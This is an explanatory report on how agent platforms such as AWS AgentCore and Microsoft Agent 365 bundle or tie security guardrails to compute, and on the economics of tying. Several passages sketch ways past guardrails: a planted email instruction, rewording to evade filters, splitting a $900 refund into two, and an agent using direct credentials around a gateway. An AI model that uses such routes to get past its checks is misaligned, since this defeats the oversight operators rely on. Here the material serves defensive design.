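# Security features bundled with compute as a competitive strategy for agent platforms

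## What it means to bundle agent security with compute

Bundling agent security with compute means providing security controls for AI agents together with the rented processing power the agents run on. Many cloud companies now provide both. The bundled controls range from free settings that any customer can switch off to controls that work only on the provider's own servers.

### Agents, and why their controls sit partly outside the model

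An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as databases, payment systems or code. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, checking the result and planning again. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system, a step the model could not take without tools. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, and then try again.

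Attackers can also gain more from an agent than from a chatbot because an agent can act. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. An agent that follows these instructions may send the messages, while a chatbot misled by them gives a bad answer.

Developers train models to resist such tricks, but some still work. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes the model from the tools it can call, the harness (the software that runs the loop and passes the model's requests to the tools) and the environment in which everything runs. According to Anthropic, the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure does. A model that obeys a planted instruction may do little harm in a sealed environment with few permissions,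 but a great deal if it has wide access to files and a store of passwords.

Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in directing attention to the other layers, but others recommend much the same design, including government agencies that have no models to sell. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises builders to treat the model as an "untrusted planner" whose proposals must pass explicit rules before they are carried out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may bypass their instructions and recommends constraints that agents cannot override. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, argues for a deterministic box around the agent, which applies fixed rules and does not rely on the model's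 judgement.

Some of an agent's safety has to come from the model, because a sandbox can't prevent every mistake. Anthropic describes a user who tells an agent to delete the past month's emails and everything from a certain sender. The user means only that sender's emails from the past month, but the agent deletes every email that fits either description. It had permission for each deletion, so a rule about which mailbox it may touch would not have helped.

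A guardrail, then, is any control outside the agent's own model that limits, checks or records what the agent does.

### Five kinds of guardrail

A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows what the different guardrails are for. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers, and gives it broad access to the finance system, email and contract files. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and then alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

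To isolate a running agent, the operator puts it in a container or a virtual machine, a walled-off portion of a server, and restricts its files, processor time and network connections. One common restriction is a list of approved internet domains, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its infrastructure controls. The server blocks connections to any other domain, so even an agent under an attacker's control has trouble sending stolen data out. Isolation would have kept the purchasing attack from spreading to neighbouring systems, but it would not have stopped a fraudulent payment made through the finance tool, because the agent was supposed to have that tool.

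Identity and credentials establish which agent is acting and for whom. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, divides this into telling agents apart from people, granting them rights, and linking each agent to the user who delegated the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys, since attackers can steal shared or unchanging keys. In the purchasing case, the attacker acted under the agent's trusted identity, which made the records look legitimate and delayed detection.

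Permission policies are written rules that govern tool calls by specifying which agent may take which action on which resource, and under what conditions. They need an enforcement point, the part of the system that blocks or allows each action. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes one built as a gateway between the agent and its tools. Under one of its rules, an agent may delete something, cancel something or change a password only if the user's own request contained a matching word. If a call breaks the rule, it doesn't run, and the agent receives an error with the reason. The agent may then retry, choose another action or stop.

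The researchers tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a public test that uses planted text to try to divert agents from their tasks. They replayed reference calls for 949 pairs of user tasks and attacks. Replay can show which calls the rules block, but not how a live agent behaves after a refusal, and an attacker might reach the same goal through a different sequence of calls.

When and where the system checks permissions also matters. If it checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) adds that fixed roles are too coarse for agents, and that the decision should depend on factors such as the user's identity and the sensitivity of the data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) contrasts checks that run inside the agent's process, where an attacker can exert influence through the model, with a gateway in a separate trust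 domain, which the agent's process does not control.

Filters on inputs and outputs scan text for planted instructions, secrets or forbidden content. They are the most widely deployed defence, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). But a filter checks wording, so an attacker can get past it by expressing a harmful meaning in harmless-looking words. It also misses harm that occurs outside the session it monitors.

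Logs record each of the agent's tool calls, changes to its memory, and messages to other agents, with the time and the agent's identity. They prevent little by themselves, but investigators depend on them after an incident, so the agent must not be able to alter them. In another scenario from the same agencies, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. *SoK* therefore recommends logs that accept only additions and are stored on a different machine.

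A customer could in principle get these guardrails from different suppliers, but some are much easier to separate from the servers than others. Isolation depends on whoever runs the machine. A filter needs only the text, so an independent security firm can offer one for agents hosted almost anywhere. A permission gateway falls in between, because it can sit anywhere on the path from the agent to its tools, but the hosting company usually controls much of that path.

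### Four commercial arrangements

An agent platform is a service that hosts agents and connects them to models, tools and data. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as any organisation that hosts independently supplied agents, distributes them, routes tasks to them or coordinates their work. Platform vendors also sell guardrails. Microsoft, for example, sells a product that combines an agent registry with access limits, audit logs and threat protection.

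Three terms describe how a vendor can join such guardrails to its servers. A bundle is two products sold together at one price, whether or not the customer can also buy them apart. A tie is an arrangement in which one product can be had, or works properly, only with another from the same vendor. A default is the setting that applies when the customer does nothing. People often use "bundled" for all of the following, though they leave the customer with very different choices:

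- A free default that the customer can switch off. The platform scans whatever its agents read for planted instructions, unless the customer turns the scan off and connects another firm's.
- A discounted bundle. Hosting and a permission gateway cost less together than apart, and the customer can still buy either one alone.
- A contractual tie. The hosting contract obliges the customer to pay for the platform's agent logs, although a rival's logging service would work just as well.
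- A technical tie. The platform's permission gateway runs only on the platform's own servers, so a customer that moves its agent elsewhere has to leave the gateway behind.

LexisNexis' *Tying and bundling meaning*, a legal glossary, likewise separates ties made by contract from ties made by technical integration. It also distinguishes pure bundling, in which the vendor sells only the package, from mixed bundling, in which the parts are also sold separately. The discounted bundle above is mixed. Pure bundling has about the same effect on the customer as a tie.

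The tie between hosting and security can also run in either direction. Freie Universität Berlin, drawing on European competition law, defines tying as making the sale of one product (the tying product) conditional on the purchase of another (the tied product). If the hosting contract requires customers to use the platform's logs, hosting is the tying product, and rival sellers of logging services stand to lose. If the gateway works only on the platform's servers, customers who want the gateway must rent those servers. The gateway is then the tying product, and rival hosting companies stand to lose, as does any customer that later wants to leave. A platform can also make hosting the tying product through its technical design, by giving outside guardrails no way to connect.

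A discount can shut out a rival even when customers are free to buy from it. Suppose hosting costs 100 a month, the permission gateway costs 20, and the two together cost 105. A customer that buys its gateway from an independent firm loses the discount of 15, so that firm must charge 5 or less to match the package. If a gateway costs 8 to provide, an equally efficient rival loses money on every sale at that price. The European Commission (2026) uses this reasoning for multi-product discounts in its guidelines on how dominant companies may treat competitors. It subtracts the whole discount from the price of each product separately and checks whether the result covers the vendor's cost for that product.

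One product can fall under more than one of these headings. A gateway may be free, on by default and unable to run anywhere else, which makes it both a default and a technical tie, even though the customer can switch it off. So a guardrail can be free or optional and still be tied to the vendor's servers.

### The safety of one customer and overall safety

A company choosing a guardrail considers how likely an attack on its own agents is to succeed and what it would lose. Overall safety depends on the expected harm from agents to everyone. This includes harm to customers who wouldn't buy protection on their own, harm to third parties from hijacked agents, and harm from failures that affect many customers at once.

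A bundled guardrail can make a platform safer overall than a stronger independent product does, because it also protects customers who would otherwise have no guardrail. Suppose all of a platform's customers face the same attacks. Half buy an independent guardrail that stops 95% of attacks and the other half buy nothing, so 47.5% of attacks across the platform are stopped. The platform then turns on its own guardrail, which stops 80% of attacks, and everyone drops the independent product. The customers who had bought that product are now less protected, but the share of attacks stopped across the platform rises to 80%.

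The company that runs an agent does not bear all the harm the agent causes. When the attacker in the purchasing case rewrites contracts, suppliers may lose money too. If a hijacked email agent sends malicious links to everyone in an address book, most of the victims will have had no say in which guardrail the agent's owner bought. A customer that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend less on protection than third parties would want.

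A shared guardrail, however, can fail for many customers at once. Suppose each of the 1,000 customers uses a different guardrail, and each guardrail has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. About 10 customers lose their protection in a typical year. If all 1,000 share one guardrail with the same 1 per cent chance of failing, the average is still 10 a year, but all 1,000 lose protection together in about one year in 100, and none do in the other years. Each customer's own risk is 1 per cent in both cases, but the shared failure can be far worse for a payment network or a hospital system that depends on hundreds of those customers.

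### Two opposed claims

One argument for bundling is that it protects the many customers who would not look for agent security themselves, because the platform can turn it on by default. Anthropic observes that the market for agent tools currently rewards shipping fast and connecting broadly, and that it has no shared baseline for what counts as secure enough. Leaving security to each buyer could therefore leave many agents poorly protected. A second argument is about engineering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that controls work best when builders design them into an agent from the start, and the company that runs the servers is well placed to do that. This argument supports integrating security more clearly than it supports tying it to one vendor's compute. Anthropic similarly argues that developers should build security into the infrastructure once rather than patch it together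 for each deployment, but it does so in support of open protocols that any vendor can adopt.

The opposing view is that bundling weakens competition and slows later improvements in security. If most customers take the platform's guardrail because it is free, discounted or unavoidable, independent security firms lose the revenue that pays for better products, and fewer outsiders examine the platform's work. The platform may also have less reason to keep improving a guardrail that customers cannot easily leave. Xie models a related problem, in which a platform's owner can raise fees, restrict access to data or favour its own agents once developers have invested in workflows, tool connections and permission settings there. Developers who expect this invest less in the first place. The model covers developers' investment, not the vendor's spending on security, so it suggests a mechanism for the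 opposing view but is not direct evidence for it.

Both claims could be true of the same product if bundling protects more customers in the first years and the vendor puts less effort into security later. The claims also rest on different guesses about what customers would do without the bundle. The case for bundling is strong if the typical customer would otherwise run its agents unprotected, but much weaker if it would have bought better security from another vendor.

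## How today's agent platforms tie guardrails to their infrastructure

Agent platforms attach guardrails to their servers at several points between an agent and its tools. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the easiest to follow in detail because AWS publishes its rule language, error messages and prices. AgentCore became generally available in October 2025. It includes a runtime that hosts agents, a gateway that passes their requests to tools, an identity service and logging. Another service, Policy, controls which requests the gateway lets through. It left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

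### A refund of $900

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent on AgentCore and lets it grant refunds below $500. A customer asks for $900 back on a faulty product, and the model decides to pay. The retailer has written its limit in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
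  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("team") &&
  principal.getTag("team") == "customer-service" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The lines in round brackets state who is acting (the principal), what they want to do and through which gateway. A live rule would give the gateway's full AWS identifier instead of the short name used here. The conditions after "when" require the caller to belong to the customer-service team and the amount to be less than 500. Small errors matter in such rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the limit in a similar example as "$500 or less", but the condition would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The same example joins the two parts of the action's name with two underscores, while AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* calls for three.

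The agent's request reaches the gateway with an access token, a signed statement from an identity provider such as Okta or Amazon Cognito about the user the agent is acting for. Cedar can read the token's details as tags, such as the team in this rule. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* notes that the model cannot invent or manipulate these details. The refund amount does come from the model, so a planted instruction could lead it to request any amount but could not change the agent's team.

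The agent first gets a list of available tools from the gateway. The gateway leaves out any tool that the rules never allow that agent to use, so an agent from another team gets a list without the refund tool. The customer-service agent's list includes it because the rules allow some refunds. The customer-service agent then sends a request with the tool's name, the order number, the amount of 900 and a reason. The request follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools.

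The gateway holds the request while Cedar checks it against the rules. Cedar denies the request if any "forbid" rule matches, even if a "permit" rule also matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if a "permit" rule matches and denies it if none does. Here the only "permit" rule does not match because 900 is not below 500, so the refund tool never receives the request.

The agent receives an error instead. In AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the error reads "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", followed by the reason, "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". The message does not mention the $500 limit. Unless the retailer has also put the limit in the agent's instructions, the agent cannot explain the refusal to the customer and may try other amounts.

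The platform also logs the decision. *Bedrock in 2026*, by the infrastructure engineer 3h4x (2026), describes an audit trail that shows what the gateway allowed, what it blocked and why. AgentCore sends its records to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, in the retailer's own account. An auditor could find the refused $900 there even if the agent had told the customer the money was on its way.

### What the check can miss

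An ordinary Cedar rule evaluates each request separately, so the agent could pay the $900 as two refunds of $450. AWS offers "temporal" policies for such cases, which can take into account the session a call belongs to. The gateway recognises a session by an identifier that the customer's software must generate and send with every request. If the software sent a new identifier with the second refund, the gateway could not link the two refunds. The identifier should therefore come from code that the model cannot influence.

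Policy also checks only tool calls. The gateway always lets agents fetch the stored prompts and documents that an MCP server offers. It also cannot check traffic that bypasses it. If the agent has a password for the payment system, it can request the refund there directly. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers have been able to close one such route since June 2026 by setting software hosted on AgentCore's runtime to accept calls only from their gateway.

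The rule itself may also be wrong. Customers can describe a rule in ordinary English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. AWS then checks that the tools and parameters in the rule exist, and uses mathematical analysis to look for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other. The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In one of AWS's examples, a retailer discounts bulk orders but excludes limited-edition products. Someone edits the exclusion so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive because it allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter.

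AWS extended this approach on 1 December 2026 with Greenlight, which is in preview. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Greenlight drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Before accepting a change, the company can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the results as unbreakable rules that agents provably follow. But the proof covers only what follows from the rules, not whether the company chose the right ones. For example, ten fraudulent refunds of $400 would all comply with the $500 limit.

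### What AWS charges and where its guardrails run

AWS sells most of its guardrails separately and charges by use. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* lists policy checks at $25 per million and gateway calls at $5 per million. The identity service costs $10 per million requests for tokens or keys, but it is free for customers who use it through AgentCore's runtime or gateway. This bundle saves customers very little. In AWS's example, 10,000 users generate 150,000 identity requests a month, which would cost $1.50 without the discount.

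The guardrails are also cheap compared with the servers. In AWS's example, a customer-service agent handles a million ten-minute sessions a month, with ten tool calls in each. The servers cost $6,703, and the customer pays for the model separately. At list prices, checking all ten million calls would add $250 for Policy and $50 for the gateway, or about 4.5 per cent of the server bill. An independent firm selling only policy checks would have to compete with the monthly price of $250.

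Isolation comes with the runtime, so it has no separate price. Each session runs in its own small virtual machine, and agents run without elevated privileges unless the customer changes the setting. Policy, by contrast, takes effect only after the customer attaches it to a gateway. It then blocks every tool call that no rule permits.

Since June 2026, AWS customers have been able to use Policy to apply filters from Bedrock Guardrails, which scan traffic for planted instructions, harmful content and sensitive data. Bedrock Guardrails charges for each type of check. AWS also lets customers limit how many requests each caller may make, at no extra charge. If the limiter has a temporary fault, AWS lets the request through to avoid blocking the customer's business. The limit is useful against runaway costs, but customers should not rely on it alone to stop an attacker.

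An agent can run outside AWS and still use most of these services. The gateway has a web address and accepts standard MCP requests, so an agent hosted elsewhere can send it tool calls. The gateway can also pass requests to tools, agents and models on other companies' servers. 3h4x notes that customers could replace the gateway with their own MCP server without changing the agent's code.

The gateway and its policy engine, however, run on AWS. 3h4x describes the design as open protocols for the traffic and proprietary systems for managing it. The technical tie to AWS is therefore mainly in running the guardrail, and much less in running the agent. Greenlight loosens this tie somewhat because it can also send its rules to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from AWS. Cedar is also open source, so a customer can move the text of the refund rule to another platform, but that platform would also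 need to supply the tags and the amount in a form the rule can use.

AWS is still adding to this layer. In December 2026 it previewed separate identities for individual agents (KBY Technologies, *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, 2026). Industry analyst Hinchcliffe concludes in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* (2026) that the company wants to govern the work agents do as well as supply the computing power. The prices fit that reading, since the checks earn little themselves but route every tool call through AWS, including calls from agents that run elsewhere.

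### Microsoft's controls over other companies' agents

Microsoft builds on the systems companies already use to manage employees. Its Agent 365, a paid product launched in May 2026, keeps a registry of a company's agents and applies Microsoft's security tools to them. Entra manages the agents' identities, Defender looks for attacks and Purview protects data. Administrators can limit which tools and data an agent may use, and can block risky agents or retire inactive ones automatically.

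Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). This figure is a better measure of how widely the registry has spread than of how well agents are protected. When a company connects another platform, Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into the registry, and a registered agent may not be subject to any strict rule.

The connected platforms include Amazon's AgentCore, Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, OpenAI, Salesforce, Databricks and Snowflake, and many belong to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft is giving agents on these platforms an Entra Agent ID, the same kind of identity its own agents have. The extension is in preview, its capabilities vary by platform, and Microsoft expects to finish the rollout in December 2026. With an Entra identity, a company can manage an agent from creation to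 retirement, assess its risk and revoke its access. It can also apply Conditional Access, which makes access depend on circumstances such as that risk.

If the refund agent ran on AWS and the retailer used Agent 365, Microsoft would list the agent, assess its risk and show its activity where the connection supports this. The AWS gateway would still check the $900. If Microsoft's tools flagged the agent as compromised, the retailer could revoke its Entra identity, but this would only shut the agent out of systems that rely on that identity. Any separate AWS credentials would keep working until someone revoked them too.

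Microsoft's agent security controls require its identity system and administration tools, but not its rented servers. A customer can thus rent servers from Amazon or Google and still buy agent security from Microsoft.

### Agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Microsoft lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as platforms with their own agents, but the company that makes a model does not always supply the servers. In April 2026 AWS opened a limited preview of Bedrock Managed Agents, which run OpenAI's models on AWS infrastructure. dgallitelli (2026) links the service to Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI. AWS also advertises Anthropic's managed agents as natively available on AWS.

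AWS's ready-made harness works with models from several companies. Its recommended default in commercial regions has been Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 since November 2026, but customers can choose OpenAI's models instead. AgentCore's gateway can also switch to another company's model when the first is overloaded or unreachable.

One agent may therefore combine a model from OpenAI, servers and a permission gateway from AWS, and an identity from Microsoft. A customer who uses this combination is not locked into one company's package, but may still depend on each supplier for a different guardrail. Responsibility is also harder to trace. If the agent pays a fraudulent refund, the fault may lie in the model, the gateway's rule or an identity that someone should have revoked, and three companies hold the relevant records.

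### The five kinds of guardrail compared

AWS and Microsoft both cover all five kinds of guardrail to some extent. AWS charges for each service by use, while Microsoft includes its controls in paid products. In the table, "elsewhere" means on servers that are neither in the customer's AWS account nor owned by Microsoft.

| Guardrail | AWS: price | AWS: agents hosted elsewhere | Microsoft Agent 365: agents hosted elsewhere |
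|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Included in the paid runtime | No; the runtime works only on AWS's servers | Left to the host; Microsoft offers containment for agents on employees' devices |
| Identity and credentials | Free through the runtime or gateway; otherwise $10 per million tokens or keys | Yes | Yes, in preview |
| Permission policies | $25 per million checks, plus $5 per million gateway calls | Yes, for calls sent through the AWS gateway | Partly; supported access rules vary by platform |
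| Filters | Paid, by type of check | Yes, for traffic sent through AWS | Partly; Microsoft extends its internet traffic filtering to agents |
| Logs | Paid, at CloudWatch rates | Yes, for calls sent through the AWS gateway | Yes, on supported platforms |

Only isolation requires an agent to run on AWS's own servers. The other four features also work for an agent that runs elsewhere, as long as its requests, text or records pass through a service that AWS operates.

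### Controls that need the owner of the servers

To isolate many customers' agents on one server, the host needs a layer beneath them that divides up the processor and memory. AgentCore uses AWS's Nitro layer for this, according to Constellation Research. An outside security firm cannot install its own product at that level, because doing so would give it access to other customers' agents.

Customers can still add further isolation within the compute they rent. In November 2026, AWS began letting agents on its dedicated servers run their own virtual machines, which can serve as sandboxes for code the agents have written. An independent firm could supply these sandboxes, but AWS remains responsible for isolating customers from one another.

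Credentials that the agent never sees also have to be stored in a trusted place outside it. In the refund example, the agent holds a token for the gateway, and the gateway uses its own credentials to reach the refund tool. An attacker who takes over the agent cannot steal those credentials from it, but can still ask the gateway to use them. When an agent has to prove its identity to an outside provider, AgentCore can keep the private key in AWS's key store, which signs each proof and records each signing.

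A company doesn't need to own the servers to run a gateway that holds passwords and adds them to approved requests. The host does have one advantage, which is that it knows which software is running where and can vouch for it. Microsoft's Entra accepts this kind of proof of identity from some other platforms, so nobody has to create and store a permanent password. This requires the host's cooperation, but a different company can supply the identity service.

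The host is also in the best position to stop an agent from going around its guardrails. An independent gateway can refuse the $900 refund, but only someone who controls the network or the payment system can close a direct connection between the agent and the payment system. AWS can offer customers a setting that makes hosted software reject any call that doesn't come through its own gateway. An independent gateway would need an equivalent setting that names it as the permitted caller.

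### Controls that other companies can supply

Deciding whether to allow a tool call requires only the rule and the facts of the request, so any company could run a check such as comparing 900 with 500. PolicyLayer's *AWS just made the case for deterministic policy at the MCP gateway* presents AWS's design as confirmation of PolicyLayer's own, which also applies fixed rules at a gateway outside the model. PolicyLayer has an obvious interest in presenting itself as an equal of AWS, but its product shows that this control doesn't have to come from a cloud company.

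AWS even lets customers add their own checks. Since September 2026, its harness has been able to call a function of the customer's choice before each tool call and skip the tool call if the function returns no. The function runs on AWS, but the customer could write it to consult an outside policy service, so that the outside firm makes the decision and AWS enforces it. The retailer could then apply the same refund limit to agents on several platforms, though this would add a short delay and another supplier that can fail.

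Filters are similarly easy to separate. AWS lets customers attach a function to the gateway that can remove or change parts of a response before the agent receives it, and customers could use an outside firm's filter there. 3h4x makes an exception for one AWS product, which it considers very hard for a customer to reproduce. The product translates a company's written policy into formal logic and checks a model's answers against it, with an accuracy that AWS puts at up to 99 per cent. But the difficulty of reproducing it comes from the expertise required and has little to do with who owns the servers.

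Records of tool calls have to come from the gateway, the runtime or the tool, because a hijacked agent could give a false account of its own actions. Anyone can analyse the records afterwards if the platform releases them. AgentCore has supported OpenTelemetry, an open format for such records, since its general release, and AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Now Generally Available for Building and Scaling AI Agents* (2025) lists Datadog, LangSmith and Langfuse among the outside tools that can read them. Outside tools may also do more with the records than the host does. 3h4x found that AWS had no searchable way to trace an agent's output back through the documents, tool calls, model version and instructions behind it, and turned to open-source software to build one.

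## Why a platform gives security away or ties it

In AWS's own example, policy checks add about 4.5 per cent to the server bill, but the gateway that performs them runs only on AWS. A platform might price a guardrail this low, or tie it to compute, because joint supply costs less, because a safer platform attracts more business, or because the tie weakens a competitor. Waldman, writing on Apple's App Store in Antitrust Chronicle (2021), sorts the plausible motives for tying into efficiency, price discrimination and leverage, which means using power in one market to gain power in another.

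### The single monopoly profit argument

American courts long condemned ties on the theory that a monopolist could use one monopoly to acquire a second. Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago replied that the second monopoly would earn nothing extra, because a buyer will pay only so much for the two products together. Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that takes one second of machine time and ten punch cards. If cards cost a cent each on the open market, the owner of the only computer can charge 90 cents for the machine time. If the owner instead makes customers buy its cards at 10 cents each, the cards use up the whole dollar and the machine time has to be free. The owner then earns $1 minus the 10 cents it pays for the cards, which is the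 same 90 cents.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose only one platform sells compute, which is worth 100 to each buyer and costs nothing to supply. The platform's guardrail adds 20 to that value, a rival's adds 30, and each costs 5 to supply. If the platform sells the two separately, competition pushes the price of its guardrail down to 5. The rival's guardrail is worth 10 more, so the rival can charge 15. A buyer who pays 15 for something worth 30 has 15 of value left over, which the platform can collect by charging 115 for compute. If the platform instead ties its guardrail to compute, it can sell the pair for 120, but the guardrail costs it 5, so it again nets 115.

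On this argument, a monopolist that ties two products must have some reason other than earning a second monopoly profit. Chicago School economists suggested that it might tie them to save money by supplying them together, to protect its reputation, or to price discriminate.

### What the tie does to the rival

The tie leaves the platform's profit unchanged but cuts the rival's. Every buyer now has a guardrail worth 20, so the rival can charge at most 10 for its improvement, and its margin falls from 10 to 5. The rival also has fixed costs, such as studying new attacks and building connections to each platform. If these come to 7 per customer, the rival goes from earning 3 per customer to losing 2, so it leaves the market and its better guardrail is no longer available.

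A tie can take so much of the market from rivals that they cannot cover their costs, which economists call foreclosure. Whether this happens depends on where else a rival can sell. Suppose a rival's fixed costs equal 7 per potential customer across all platforms. It earns 10 on each customer of the platforms that do not tie, and an average of 5 on each customer of the one that does. The rival can survive as long as the tying platform has no more than 60 per cent of the customers. If that platform also prevents outside guardrails from connecting, the rival earns nothing there, and the limit falls to 30 per cent. AWS lets customers connect outside checks and filters, so its case is closer to the 60 per cent limit.

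*Why Tie A Product Consumers Do Not Use?* (Carlton, Gans and Waldman, 2007) works through a similar case with Microsoft's media player. It assumes that a rival's player is better, but that having Microsoft's player already installed saves customers some trouble. Including Microsoft's player in Windows cuts the rival's profit per customer from $10 to $3 and raises Microsoft's from $13 to $18. Customers still buy and use the rival's player. Microsoft gains because customers would now lose less by going without the rival's player, which forces the rival to lower its price.

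A platform can put the same pressure on a rival by giving its guardrail away. According to *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets* (Carlton and Waldman, 2005), a tie is equivalent to a price of zero for the tied product if customers can add a competing product to it. In the agent example, a free guardrail holds the rival's price to 10 and lets the platform charge 120 for compute. If buyers still choose the rival's guardrail, the platform doesn't have to supply its own, so it nets 120 instead of 115, with the extra 5 coming out of the rival's margin.

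The platform would lose that 5 if the rival left, so this motive gives it a reason to squeeze the rival but not to drive it out. It may still drive the rival out by accident, because it cannot see the rival's fixed costs. The figures also omit harm to third parties. For example, a hijacked agent might rewrite a supplier's contracts. The better guardrail would make that less likely, but neither the buyer's valuation nor the platform's profit includes the supplier's loss.

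### When the rival's exit pays

Whinston's 1990 paper explains when a monopolist gains by driving a rival out. He starts with two products that people use separately. One firm has a monopoly in the first and competes in the second with a rival that has fixed costs. If the firm sells the two only as a bundle, it loses the profit on both whenever a customer chooses the rival, so it cuts its price sharply to keep customers. For example, if it earns a profit of 100 on the first product and the second costs it 5, it would rather sell the bundle for 10 than lose the sale. Whinston calls this strategic foreclosure.

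The price cuts also hurt the monopolist, so in the simplest version of Whinston's model, bundling is profitable only if the rival leaves the market. The rival knows this, and if the monopolist can easily return to separate sales, the rival can stay and wait for it to do so. The threat to bundle works only if the monopolist commits itself, and product design is one way to do that. Whinston mentions an accusation that IBM built more storage into its central processors to block sales of compatible memory. For a platform, a technical tie is therefore a more credible threat than a discount or a default setting, because the platform can change those at short notice, while redesigning a gateway that works only on its own servers takes much longer.

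Compute and guardrails are complements because customers use them together. For complements used in fixed proportions, Whinston found that the Chicago argument holds even when the rival has fixed costs, provided that the monopolist's product is essential, meaning that nobody can use the rival's product without it. The monopolist then does at least as well by selling separately, because a better complement makes its own product more valuable and it can charge for some of that value.

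A hosted guardrail needs compute, but not any particular platform's compute. Suppose other companies now offer compute worth 70 and sell it at its cost of zero. A buyer can run the rival's guardrail there, so the platform can charge only 30 for its own compute, which is how much more it is worth. If the platform ties its guardrail to its compute, it still gets only 30 while the rival is selling, and it has to pay 5 to supply the guardrail. Once the rival has left the market, however, buyers who use other compute have no guardrail, so the platform can charge 50 for a pair that costs it 5.

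| Situation | Platform's profit per buyer, no other compute | Platform's profit per buyer, other compute worth 70 | Rival's margin per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold apart | 115 | 30 | 10 |
| Tied, rival still selling | 115 | 25 | 5 |
| Tied, rival gone | 115 | 45 | None |

With other compute available, the tie costs the platform 5 per buyer each year until the rival leaves the market, then gains it 15 a year. Competition in compute makes this tie profitable, although it might seem to make a harmful tie less likely. The example assumes that nobody else sells a guardrail. If several independent firms did, the platform would have to outlast all of them.

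Whinston also considers a rival's product that some customers use without the monopolist's product, such as a spare part for a machine they already own. A tie cuts the rival off from buyers who need both products. If the rival then leaves the market, the monopolist can take over spare-part sales too. Companies that run agents on their own servers are a comparable market for guardrails, and AWS already sells its gateway to customers who host agents elsewhere.

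In these models, buyers usually lose when a rival leaves the market, because prices rise and they have fewer choices. The combined effect on buyers and sellers is uncertain, partly because the rival no longer incurs its fixed costs.

### Protecting compute from a portable guardrail

A platform may also tie security to protect its position in compute. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) models a monopolist and a potential challenger with a better complement. The challenger can sell its complement immediately but can't enter the monopolist's main market until the second period. It would want to enter then because a firm that sells both products keeps more of the value its complement creates.

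The challenger may need sales in both periods to recover the cost of launching the complement, though. Suppose the launch costs 18 per customer and the challenger would earn 10 per customer in each period, or 20 in total. A tie that cuts the first period's margin to 5 reduces the total to 15, so the challenger never launches the complement and has no reason to enter the main market. A tie can have the same effect without large launch costs if the complement becomes more valuable as more people use it, because the tie keeps the challenger from building up enough users.

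Carlton and Waldman apply the model to Microsoft's decision to build its browser into Windows, because a successful rival browser might have become a substitute for Windows. They caution in their 2005 paper that most application programs have no such potential, so the model cannot explain every program Microsoft ties to Windows.

Guardrails resemble the browser more than most software does, because they can make it easier for customers to switch platforms. A company that keeps its rules, agent identities and logs with a supplier that works on every cloud can move its agents to cheaper servers without losing its protection. Suppose another platform sells equally good compute at cost, but a customer would have to spend 40 on rewriting its rules to move there. The current host can then charge up to 40 above cost. If a portable guardrail cuts the rewriting expense to 5, the host's maximum margin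 also falls to 5.

A guardrail threatens a cloud platform mainly by making other clouds easier to use, since the guardrail does not run agents itself. But a firm that operates a gateway for every cloud could also send each agent to whichever cloud is cheapest. Customers would then deal mainly with the gateway firm, and the clouds would compete almost entirely on price.

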